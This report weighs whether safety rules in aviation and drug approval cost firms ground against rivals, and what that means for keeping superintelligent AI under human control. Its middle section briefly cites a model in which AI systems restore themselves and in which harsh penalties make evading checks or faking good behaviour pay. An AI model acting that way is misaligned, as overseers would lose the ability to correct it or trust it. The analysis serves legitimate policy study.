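# Safety constraints accepted without competitive loss in other high-stakes technologies, and what they imply for superintelligence

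## What would it mean for a safety constraint to cost nothing in competition?

A safety constraint is a rule, test or device that limits what a technology or its operator may do, in order to prevent harm. Aircraft makers submit their designs to a regulator before the planes may carry passengers. Drug companies run years of trials before they may sell a pill. Nuclear weapons carry coded locks, and soldiers have written orders on when they may fire. These constraints add expense, take time or reduce performance, yet the firms and armies that accept them have mostly stayed competitive. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. According to one long-standing argument, a superintelligence under human control could not stay competitive, so how these firms and armies managed it matters to the debate.

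The argument is that people who want to stay in charge of a machine that thinks faster than they do must check its work, wait for answers they can understand, and sometimes forbid what it proposes. Even for today's AI agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's ability to work alone, which is what makes it worth buying. In this argument, a rival who skips the checks gets more out of the same machine, grows faster, and eventually forces the careful party to choose between irrelevance and giving up the checks.

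Wei Dai (2013), in the discussion under *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, put this in a form that people still use. Dai expected AI capability to arrive in spurts, each with a new architecture, so developers could do little of the safety work in advance. After each spurt, careful developers would have to do more safety work while others deployed. Because AIs are easy to copy, uncontrolled ones could take over whole economic niches during even a short delay. The only solution Dai saw was a singleton.

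The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to enforce would qualify. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, and no healthier neighbour is left to overtake it. It therefore matters whether the argument is right, because if controlled AI can compete with its rivals, nobody needs to risk a singleton to keep AI under control.

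Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explains why a smaller power would not be enough. It imagines a state that protects valuable but inefficient ways of life within its borders. That state would still have to compete with others that cared only about output, and it might even drop its protections early, once its leaders foresaw that competition. Bostrom was writing about digital minds that give up leisure and perhaps consciousness to work harder, and Dai later applied the reasoning to control over AI. More recent work describes the same mechanism without the singleton. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that those who resist replacing people with machines lose their place to those who do not, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts the same for anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions.

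The common reply is that this argument proves too much. Dai's opponent in the 2013 thread pointed out that the same reasoning would have condemned progress in biology, physics and even conventional explosives. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a current version of the reply, quoted by O'Reilly: "Safety is amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions." The journalist Derek Thompson, summarizing Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writes that new technologies have normally gone through a period of safety chaos until regulation caught up. On this view, industries and armies routinely survive accepting burdensome constraints.

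They do. But "survive" can mean at least two things here, and the reply works for only one of them.

### Absolute loss and competitive loss

An absolute loss is what a party loses by accepting a constraint, whatever its rivals do. A competitive loss is what it loses to those rivals because of the constraint. Suppose ten manufacturers each earn 100 million a year, and a new compulsory test costs each of them 10 million while buyers pay no more than before. The industry as a whole loses 100 million, but no firm loses anything to another, and market shares stay the same.

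The economist Thomas Schelling found the same structure in professional hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report on why players went without helmets even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Some were vain, and many believed that a helmet would slow them down and put them at a disadvantage. One player said that going without was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear helmets. A teammate of Green's said he would wear one from then on, whatever people said, but Schelling noted that viewers in Boston could see he did not.

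EconPort, an economics teaching site, turns the helmet story into a game between two teams. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bareheaded team beats a helmeted one 55 times in 100. If both teams make the same choice, each wins 50, but players get hurt when both go bareheaded. When both wear helmets, any lost speed is an absolute loss to every player, but it doesn't change either team's standing. Players don't put helmets on alone because a team that did so would win five fewer games. People's conduct under competition is therefore poor evidence of what they want. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) argues that the rules people support are better evidence of their values than their individual choices are, and applies the point to the American law that makes employers pay extra for overtime.

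Restraint can also cause a relative loss without an absolute one. In Schelling's general version of the problem, *k* is the size of the smallest group whose members end up better off by restraining themselves even though everyone else carries on as before. These members have no absolute loss, but they still trail the free riders, who benefit from the restraint without exercising any. Whether the members can accept this depends on how trailing affects them.

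Bostrom's 2004 essay distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. One party may take the other's resources until nothing remains, or the slower party may keep everything it has, perhaps forever, while its share of a growing total shrinks towards nothing. Dai's argument requires only the second outcome, since it grants the careful party secure rights to what it already owns on Earth. How fast that party's share shrinks depends heavily on the overall growth rate. Suppose two parties start at the same size and a constraint reduces one party's growth rate by a tenth. If the unconstrained party grows by 4 percent a year, the constrained party will be half the size of the other after about 180 years. If the unconstrained party doubles every year, this takes less than 14 years.

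### A test: *g* + *p* against *c*

This report uses its own simple accounting, only to sort the cases. Suppose a constraint sets its adopter back by *c*, in money, time or performance, and brings a gain *g*, such as customers, permissions or allies. A rival who refuses the constraint faces a penalty *p*, such as a fine, a closed market or a boycott. The adopter's position changes by *g* − *c* and the refuser's by −*p*, so the adopter moves relative to the refuser by *g* + *p* − *c*. The adopter suffers no competitive loss if *g* + *p* is at least *c*. Avoiding an absolute loss is harder, because *g* alone must be at least *c*.

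Suppose every firm earns 100 without the constraint, and the constraint costs 10.

| Situation | *g* | *p* | Adopter ends with | Refuser ends with | Competitive loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, few buyers care | 4 | 0 | 94 | 100 | Yes, 6 |
| Voluntary, many buyers care | 12 | 0 | 102 | 100 | No |
| Mandate on everyone, fine of 15 | 0 | 15 | 90 | 85 | No |
| Mandate that misses one rival | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | Yes, 10 |
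| The same, but refusal shuts the rival out of a market worth 30 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 70 | No |

The gains from a voluntary constraint have to make up for its competitive disadvantage, and sometimes they do. According to the essay *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, Alfred Nobel discovered in 1867 that mixing nitroglycerin with diatomaceous earth made an explosive slightly less powerful and vastly safer, and his factories were soon producing thousands of tons of dynamite a year. Here *c* was a little blasting power and *g* was the business of nearly every customer who wanted to avoid injury. It helped that the people at risk from a bad explosive were often the people buying it or working with it. When the harm falls on strangers, buyers have much less reason to pay for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument allows for this. As the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) summarizes it, markets can reward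 safety in aviation and self-driving cars, where it is clear who caused a crash and who is liable, but they can fail to do so when responsibility is unclear, as with social media.

A mandate, meaning a constraint imposed by an authority that can punish those who ignore it, works through *p*. With a fine of 15 for refusing a constraint that costs 10, every firm complies and ends on 90, so the loss is purely absolute. This depends on the firms paying roughly the same. If the rule costs a large company 6 and a small one 10, the small one loses 4 relative to the large one, even if the law is perfectly enforced.

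A mandate may also leave a rival unbound, either because it does not apply to that rival or because the rival ignores it. In the fourth row, the firms that obey the law trail such a rival by the full 10, even with the law fully in force at home. Schelling's whalers face the same problem. If enough ships hunt without limit, the restrained ships will not be better off for their restraint, however many there are, so what matters is how many ships stay outside the agreement. The last row shows a remedy that needs no authority over the rival's home jurisdiction. A market-access rule binds everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based, but it works only on rivals who want to sell there.

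The test is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to count a gain towards *g* even though the refuser shares it. If one careful airline makes the public less afraid of flying, every airline sells more tickets and the careful one gains no advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives much the same condition in a formal model of natural selection among AI lineages, which are families of systems that share weights and infrastructure. In the model, a lineage gives up some growth to serve humans. If the benefit only makes humanity richer, competing lineages enjoy it too, and selection goes against the lineages that serve humans. Helpfulness can persist when people single out the helpful lineages, for instance by restoring them first after a shared failure. It disappears if people cannot tell which lineages helped, or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

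The other mistake is to assume that every rival who refuses the constraint incurs the full penalty *p*. A rival incurs it only if somebody can detect the refusal, and one who can hide the refusal easily bears the effort of hiding it instead. Lo and Zhao find that penalties on misbehaving AI produce real compliance only within a range of severity. Weak penalties do not deter misbehavior, and very strong ones can make evading them or appearing to behave well more worthwhile than complying.

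These quantities are all hard to measure, especially in war, where *c* might be a lost position and *g* the goodwill of a village. The test shows which facts to look for but will not produce a figure.

### An argument on LessWrong

The difference between the two kinds of loss explains an otherwise puzzling exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Someone proposed developing a safer kind of AI that the leading laboratories could switch to when their present methods showed signs of danger. A commenter asked whether humanity had ever deliberately and successfully steered towards a technology that was safer but significantly less competitive.

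Several people thought the answer was obvious. One said that governments constantly regulate for safety, and that almost any product could be cheaper if it didn't have to meet a standard. Another gave the examples of stable explosives and medicines with milder side effects, then listed things that large parts of the world had given up or restricted, including leaded petrol, asbestos, CFCs and Project Plowshare, the American programme to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering.

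The questioner had meant a narrower kind of case, in which society deliberately developed one technology in place of another that brought private benefit but did global harm. The replacement also had to rest on a different design principle and be slightly less competitive. The best example offered was solar power in place of fossil fuels, but the questioner doubted even that one, because solar still supplied little of the world's energy and deliberate policy might not explain its progress.

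The easy examples are nearly all in rows two and three of the table, where buyers wanted the safer product or a government made everybody use it. The narrow question removes both advantages. When harm spreads over the whole planet, a buyer gains almost nothing by avoiding it, so *g* is close to zero. With no world authority, *p* is small as well. A less competitive technology should then lose, and we should expect almost no examples of one winning unless somebody deliberately makes up the difference, as subsidies do for solar panels. (If solar wins because it has become cheaper, it is no longer an example of the weaker technology winning.) The long list of regulated products therefore refutes the claim that safety always loses, but it does little to address Dai's worry about rivals beyond the reach of any regulator.

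### Choosing cases that survived

Aircraft certification, drug trials, nuclear locks and rules of engagement are useful comparisons because each constraint is burdensome, the stakes are life and death, and the parties compete hard. The most important difference among them is that aircraft makers and drug companies usually face rivals who answer to the same regulator, or who must satisfy it to reach the same customers, whereas an army can't appeal to any authority that its enemy answers to. The military cases are therefore closer to the situation Dai described and deserve more weight than the commercial ones.

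All four cases are famous because the constraint lasted, which makes them flawed as evidence. Bostrom's 2004 essay has an extreme version of the problem. Suppose that life dies out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arises. Observers would still find themselves on a planet with a long and encouraging history, because the other planets have no observers, so that history is no evidence that life usually does well. Safety constraints go through a milder version of this selection. A rule that ruined the firms bound by it probably disappeared, along with some of the firms, and few people write the history of a precaution that somebody quietly dropped. The four cases could come from a population in which nearly every constraint lasts or from one in which hardly any does. They can refute the claim that a costly constraint always ruins its adopter, and a close look can show whether *g*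 or *p* allowed each constraint to last. Estimating how often constraints last would require counting the failures too.

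## Why did the aviation industry ask to be regulated?

In the early 1920s, an American could build an aircraft and sell rides in it without a federal inspector checking the aircraft or testing the pilot. Few states required such checks themselves. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biographical essay from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator, many people feared chaos in the air, and businesses with a stake in air transport pressed the government to set safety standards. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. In another history, the FAA traces the act to pressure from the heads of aviation companies, who thought flying would fall short as a business unless the federal government stepped in.

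A regulator has some reason to overstate how widely its creation was supported. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, by the archivist Charles Downs, describes a divided industry in which manufacturers distrusted one another and the aviation lobby often could not agree on anything. Downs considers it not quite accurate that aviation was, as then secretary of commerce Herbert Hoover put it, "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". The airlines had poor aircraft, a sceptical public, no liability insurance and no proper network of airports and marked routes.

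The case for federal rules grew stronger once aviation attracted large investments. In 1925 Congress passed the Kelly Act, which gave private contractors airmail routes and the revenue guarantees they wanted. The Act led big investors to found airlines, and Downs argues that some kind of federal regulation then became inevitable.

Politics determined when regulation came. General Billy Mitchell, a war hero who wanted an independent air force, had publicly accused the government of criminal neglect after a naval airship crashed, and his allies in Congress wanted one department for all military and civil flying. President Coolidge thought a single department unnecessary and expensive. In September 1925 he referred the question to a board under Dwight Morrow, a banker and old college friend. The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and reported in little more than a month. It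 recommended keeping civil and military aviation separate and creating a bureau of air navigation in the Department of Commerce.

William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had taught wartime pilots to fly, wrote much of the bill that went to the House of Representatives. Advocates of states' rights objected that it gave the federal government control over all flying, even within a single state. Others thought the bill gave the secretary of commerce too much power, worried about the cost of airports, or held that a landowner also owned the air above the land. Mitchell's supporters revived their rival bill. The House nevertheless passed MacCracken's version easily in April 1926.

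The final Act was a compromise that applied federal licensing only to interstate and international flying, but applied traffic rules to everyone who used the airways. Downs points out that the experts who recommended the narrower licensing ignored the danger of mixing inspected and uninspected aircraft in the same sky. *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System* (Seyer, 2014) traces the Act partly to a 1919 international convention on air navigation and to practical experience of flying along the Canadian border. The first aircraft that the new Aeronautics Branch inspected, in December 1926, was a Stinson-Detroiter awaiting delivery to Canadian Air Express.

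MacCracken ran the branch and issued its first regulations on December 31, 1926. Aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics also needed licences. Violations carried a civil penalty of $500, though the FAA records that the branch held off enforcement until late March so that people could learn the rules. That March the branch awarded its first type certificate, to the Buhl Airster biplane. MacCracken took the first pilot's licence after Orville Wright declined it.

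Airlines could have adopted high standards by themselves, but they had a good reason to want the government to require them. A careless airline shared in any trust that a careful one earned, and its crashes could frighten everybody's customers. Under a mandate, the careful airline was no longer the only one paying for safety. The Act also required the Commerce Department to build and run aids to navigation, and by early 1929 a chain of light beacons crossed the continent. All the airlines shared the beacons, so none gained an advantage over another, but the beacons partly offset the industry's absolute loss from regulation.

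The airlines' later success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government shielded them from competition for decades. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* describes how the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave the federal government control over routes, fares and entry to the industry. Until Congress lifted those controls in 1978, an airline could expect fares to cover the cost of safety, and a cheaper newcomer could not start flying its routes without federal approval. Aircraft makers are a better test because they did not have this protection.

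### From a design to a daily flight

A new airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the regulator's safety standards. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build that design consistently. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, for which US regulations, as published in the eCFR, require it to conform to its approved design and be in a condition for safe operation.

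The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. First, the maker briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies for approval of the design and the factory. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must satisfy. If the design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. It can also grant an exemption, or accept a different measure that gives the same level of safety. In the third phase, the maker drafts a plan for showing compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA judges whether the proposed method is sound.

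While the maker prepares for production, the FAA audits the factory's quality system. Testing is the most rigorous phase. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, so that the test results apply to it, and the FAA then authorizes and oversees flight tests. The maker corrects any problems. After a final board confirms that the aircraft has met every requirement, the FAA issues the type certificate. It issues the production certificate once the maker has shown that it controls its factory and suppliers.

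Every new aircraft still needs its own airworthiness certificate, and inspectors continue to audit the factory. The FAA authorizes some companies to do some of this certification work on its behalf. According to the FAA (2026), an independent group within Boeing represents the agency. The group's members know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and they judge its work.

Certifying an airliner takes five to ten years and costs anywhere from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to AirlineFYI's unsigned guide *How Aircraft Are Certified*. The range is wide partly because nobody can cleanly separate the cost of certification from the cost of development. Boeing, for example, would flight-test a new aircraft even if no law required it. The regulations allow for a long process. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years, according to the copy of the rule at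 CustomsMobile, and a maker that expects to need longer must ask when it applies.

Boeing's recent aircraft have taken longer still. Boeing tested the 737 MAX 10 for 1,000 hours on the ground and over 2,000 in the air, across almost 1,000 flights, before the FAA approved it on October 20, 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The smaller MAX 7 first flew in March 2018, but the FAA approved it only in August 2026, around seven years later than expected, according to AIN's *FAA Finally Issues Type Certificate For Boeing 737 Max Airliner* (2026).

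Boeing launched the larger 777X in 2013 to compete with the Airbus A350-1000, but the company's target for entering service is 2027, according to Wicho (2026) in *Un resumen de los problemas que ha tenido el Boeing 777X*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the latest delay on engines that still lacked certification, the German trade site airliners.de reported in *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. By November 2026, Aviation Week was predicting another delay in *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*. Like a new drug, an airliner earns its maker very little until a regulator approves it, so years of waiting can easily cost more than the tests.

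### What the expense buys

Passengers cannot inspect a wing spar, and many are afraid of flying. A certificate lets them rely on somebody who did inspect it. The safety record behind that trust took a long time to build. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the death toll of civil aviation since the first powered flights at about 185,000, and a version of the same essay from the University of North Dakota (2025) gives a US airline passenger's current risk of dying as less than 1 in 98 million.

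Courts also give companies a reason to prevent crashes by making them pay for the deaths they cause. Insurers can set a premium more easily for an inspected aircraft with a licensed pilot than for an aircraft they know nothing about.

For a manufacturer, foreign recognition of its certification may matter most. Aviation authorities have agreements to accept much of each other's work, so one long examination can give an aircraft access to many markets. Without recognized certification, an aircraft is hard to sell or operate abroad. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Chinese approval but without American or European certificates, so most of the world's large airlines could not fly it. Like the market-access rules described earlier, this system heavily penalizes any manufacturer that stays outside it. Shipowners can avoid strict rules more easily, because they can register a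 vessel in a country with lax rules and still use busy ports.

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, 1988) found that airlines lost an average of about 1 percent of their market value after a serious accident, far less than the accident cost society as a whole. It found little sign that travellers avoided an airline after an accident in the years before 1978, and only weak evidence that they did in later years. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, 1989) found that share prices fell only when the airline was at fault for a crash, and that higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the fall. So investors do respond to negligence. But a 1 percent loss is a weak reason to spend heavily on preventing something as rare as a crash, and an airline with only market incentives would probably spend too little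 on safety.

Part of the damage also falls on everyone else in the business, which helps to explain why companies avoid advertising themselves as safer than their competitors. Will Hunt's 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley, examined how aviation was adopting AI. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, recounts from it that Airbus once ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, then withdrew it after many airlines objected. Airlines that fly both makes don't want passengers to compare their safety.

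The same shared interest made companies willing to exchange information about their mistakes, but only after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a national reporting scheme. NASA collected the reports so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them.

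Anyone who works in the aviation system can now file an anonymous report without fear of punishment. Analysts combine the reports with other safety data to look for patterns that precede accidents. An airline that contributes gives away very little, since its rivals cannot take its passengers by learning that one of its crews nearly landed on the wrong runway. In return, it learns about the near misses of every other airline.

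### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered many Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but instead it put new engines on the 737, which was quicker, and promised airlines that their 737 pilots would need little retraining.

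The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing added software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

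In September 2020, a House of Representatives committee that had investigated the crashes named pressure to keep up with Airbus as one of the causes. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the employees who represented the agency inside the company had a conflict of interest. It also noted that Boeing had agreed in a contract with Southwest Airlines to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down anything that might lead the FAA to require the training.

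Regulators kept the MAX out of American service for 20 months. Estimates put Boeing's direct costs, including fines, compensation and idle aircraft, at roughly $20 billion. If Boeing had paid every buyer the sum it promised Southwest for each plane, the bill for the nearly 400 planes delivered by then would have been about $400 million, a fiftieth as much.

Certification is meant to stop a dangerous aircraft before it carries anyone, and in this case it failed. Those figures show that the shortcut cost Boeing far more than it saved, which could suggest that the constraint worked. Gupta's summary of Hunt leans that way, treating the fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation as a warning to the rest of the industry. But the penalty, though enormous, came too late to deter people who were under pressure to deliver an aircraft and did not expect to pay it. Airbus answered to the same kinds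 of regulator as Boeing, so Boeing was not forced into the shortcut by an unregulated competitor. Ordinary competition between two regulated companies was enough to lead to it once one of them could hide what it was doing.

The crashes also damaged trust between regulators. China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and European officials insisted on their own review before they let it fly again. An FAA certificate loses some of its commercial value when foreign authorities stop accepting it without checking for themselves, so every American manufacturer has a stake in the FAA's independence.

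Congress tightened the constraint in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The MAX 10 is the first airliner approved under the law's full requirements, which include more safety assessment and more study of how pilots respond to failures. Ryan reports that the approval also sets deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have better protection against false sensor readings, and existing MAX aircraft must have it by October 2029. For the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

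Boeing has regained some of its authority to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA had taken over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of poor production quality. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months in which their findings were similar, the FAA returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026. The comparison is reassuring about the final check on each finished plane, although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching. It is less relevant to design approval, where the weakness behind the crashes lay.

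After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month. It had raised the cap to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. A production cap is a harsher penalty than most fines because a manufacturer with a full order book loses sales for as long as the cap lasts.

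Boeing's customers have mostly stayed. By October 2026 it held 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 alone, from more than 30 buyers. Its shares rose 6.7 percent on the day the MAX 7 won approval, according to Goytia (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with investors regarding a certificate as an asset. The orders are harder to interpret, because they may reflect either restored confidence or a lack of alternatives. An airline wanting hundreds of jets of this size has only one other large supplier, which has a long queue of its own. If buyers stayed for lack of alternatives, they are in a poor position to punish an unsafe maker, and regulators have to do more to enforce safety.

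### Pressure to go faster

On September 30, 2026, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy warned that America risked falling behind China unless regulators found ways to speed up aircraft certification while keeping flying safe. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports the speech alongside the MAX 7's certification, which took more than eight years. That time is a poor measure of red tape, because the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the delay to technical problems as well as heavier scrutiny, and passengers would not want several of those problems on their plane.

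The FAA had already proposed changes in June. Its staff repeatedly grant many of the same exemptions and write many of the same special conditions, and the proposal would put the common ones into the regulations. The agency expected this to save time and money while "maintaining or improving the level of safety", according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The proposal would also bring some American standards closer to European ones. Public comment closed on September 24, and the FAA had not then set a date for a final rule. If the agency is right about the effect on safety, the reform would cut the cost of complying with the constraint without weakening it.

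Congress has its own bills for electric air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft. Six senators from both parties sponsor one from February, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Slow certification by the FAA does not give Chinese manufacturers an advantage in the United States, because their airliners also need American certification before an American airline can fly them. The competitive loss would come in China and in other countries that accept Chinese certificates while Boeing is still waiting for its own, and it would grow if more countries accepted them. For now, a manufacturer that wants to sell everywhere has to satisfy the strictest of the big regulators, which is why Chinese manufacturers have sought European approval for the C919.

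### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

Hunt wanted to know whether competition would push aviation companies into using AI before it was safe. Many people described AI development as a race in which safety would suffer, and airlines, with thin margins and volatile fuel prices, had strong financial reasons to automate. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and examined what companies had deployed. According to Gupta's summary, Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety. Companies were using automation to predict maintenance, plan routes and support decisions, but were holding back from letting it control the flight. Military aviation was even more cautious than commercial aviation.

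Hunt considered how competition might weaken or strengthen standards. Companies may move towards lenient rules, as American firms do when they incorporate in Delaware, or encourage governments to adopt strict ones, as sometimes happens with California or the European Union. Hunt saw a gentle race to the top in aviation. Hunt's recommendations included more public spending on testing AI systems, cooperation between regulators on common standards, and more sharing of information about failures.

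AI has improved enormously since 2020, but the cockpit has changed much less. Autopilots on current airliners still follow fixed, predictable rules, and no commercial aircraft relies on machine learning to fly without a pilot. European regulators have begun a broad rulemaking programme for aviation AI, while the FAA has published a first roadmap and is waiting for industry standards to mature. AI has spread faster outside flight control. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a report from an industry forum, describes AI and data-driven tools as rapidly transforming aviation, including the analysis of safety data.

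Hunt's prediction has therefore held up so far, but the reason may be certification rather than competition favouring safety. A company that rushed a learning autopilot to completion would get no quick reward, because it could not legally sell the autopilot to an airline without certification. Gupta's summary lists the long approval process and the lack of agreed tests among the reasons for slow adoption. The 737 MAX is harder to reconcile with Hunt's optimism, because its fatal software was conventional, regulators already had a process for approving it, and Boeing was in a hurry to catch Airbus.

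## Did compulsory drug trials weaken drug makers?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence for it and approved it. This is known as approval regulation. Economists have studied its drawbacks closely, partly because Congress made approval much harder to get in 1962, which let them compare the industry before and after. They have mostly asked how many new drugs the law kept from the public. That question has a different answer from the question of whether the law put any company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

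### Two disasters and two laws

The FDA's first law, from 1906, mainly let it act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs that were already on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, without testing it properly, and more than 100 patients died. The following year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not reject the application within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

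According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the 1938 law did not let the FDA demand evidence that a drug worked, and it left tests on people effectively unsupervised. The danger of this became clear with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the evidence inadequate. But about 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. Some 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 women reported as pregnant, and ten of their babies had deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

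In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug had the effect its maker claimed. Companies now needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and new drugs were no longer approved automatically after 60 days. Seidman illustrates the change with Parke-Davis's submissions, which grew from 27 pages for a drug in 1938 to 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968.

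Aviation leaders had urged Congress to regulate them, but the push for drug laws came more from the regulator. The agency had wanted more authority well before the 1937 deaths, according to a former FDA employee's review in Asterisk of *Reputation and Power*, a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In 1962 its reform bill was failing when the staff of Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. Congress passed the law within three months.

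### What a new drug has to pass

A company today first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people. Unless the agency objects within 30 days, the trials can start. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for early signs that it works. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, assigned at random to one or the other. The company then submits all its evidence, and the FDA typically takes six months to a year to decide whether to approve the drug. For rare or deadly diseases, the agency often accepts smaller trials, or an early sign such as a shrinking tumour instead of evidence that patients live longer.

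Human trials and the final review commonly take eight to ten years, after several years of laboratory work. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The rate is lower for cancer drugs, and it depends on how analysts count a drug tested against several diseases.

Estimates of the cost vary even more. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated about $2.6 billion for each approved drug, using confidential figures from ten companies. Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public company accounts and estimated a median of about $1 billion. The two groups also studied different companies and different mixes of drugs. Both figures include spending on drugs that failed and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. That return made up nearly half of the Tufts figure. Tufts used a rate of 10.5 percent a year, so a dollar spent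 ten years before approval counts as $2.71.

As with aircraft certification, none of these figures is the cost of regulation alone, because a careful company would run some of the trials anyway. Calculating the cost of the law itself requires an estimate of what the industry would have done without it.

### Peltzman's forecast

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound that nobody had previously marketed. American patients gained about 42 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

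*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes how Peltzman tried to explain the fall. His model assumed that companies respond to higher demand, measured by prescriptions and spending on doctors, by introducing more new drugs some years later. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the amendments. Far fewer appeared than the model predicted, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

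Peltzman then asked whether patients had at least stopped wasting money on useless drugs. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they gained experience with it. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. As Seidman reports the figures, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and lost information, plus $50 million in higher prices because existing drugs faced less competition. Reason (1973), a libertarian magazine, gave the net loss as $250–500 million a year, comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on everything Americans spent on drugs.

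These totals left out the disasters the law might prevent and the breakthroughs it might delay. Peltzman thought the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress, but he considered this part of the calculation speculative.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, whose subcommittee held hearings on the subject in 1973, challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his case depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed, but he did mention two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, in the worst cases blinding them, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

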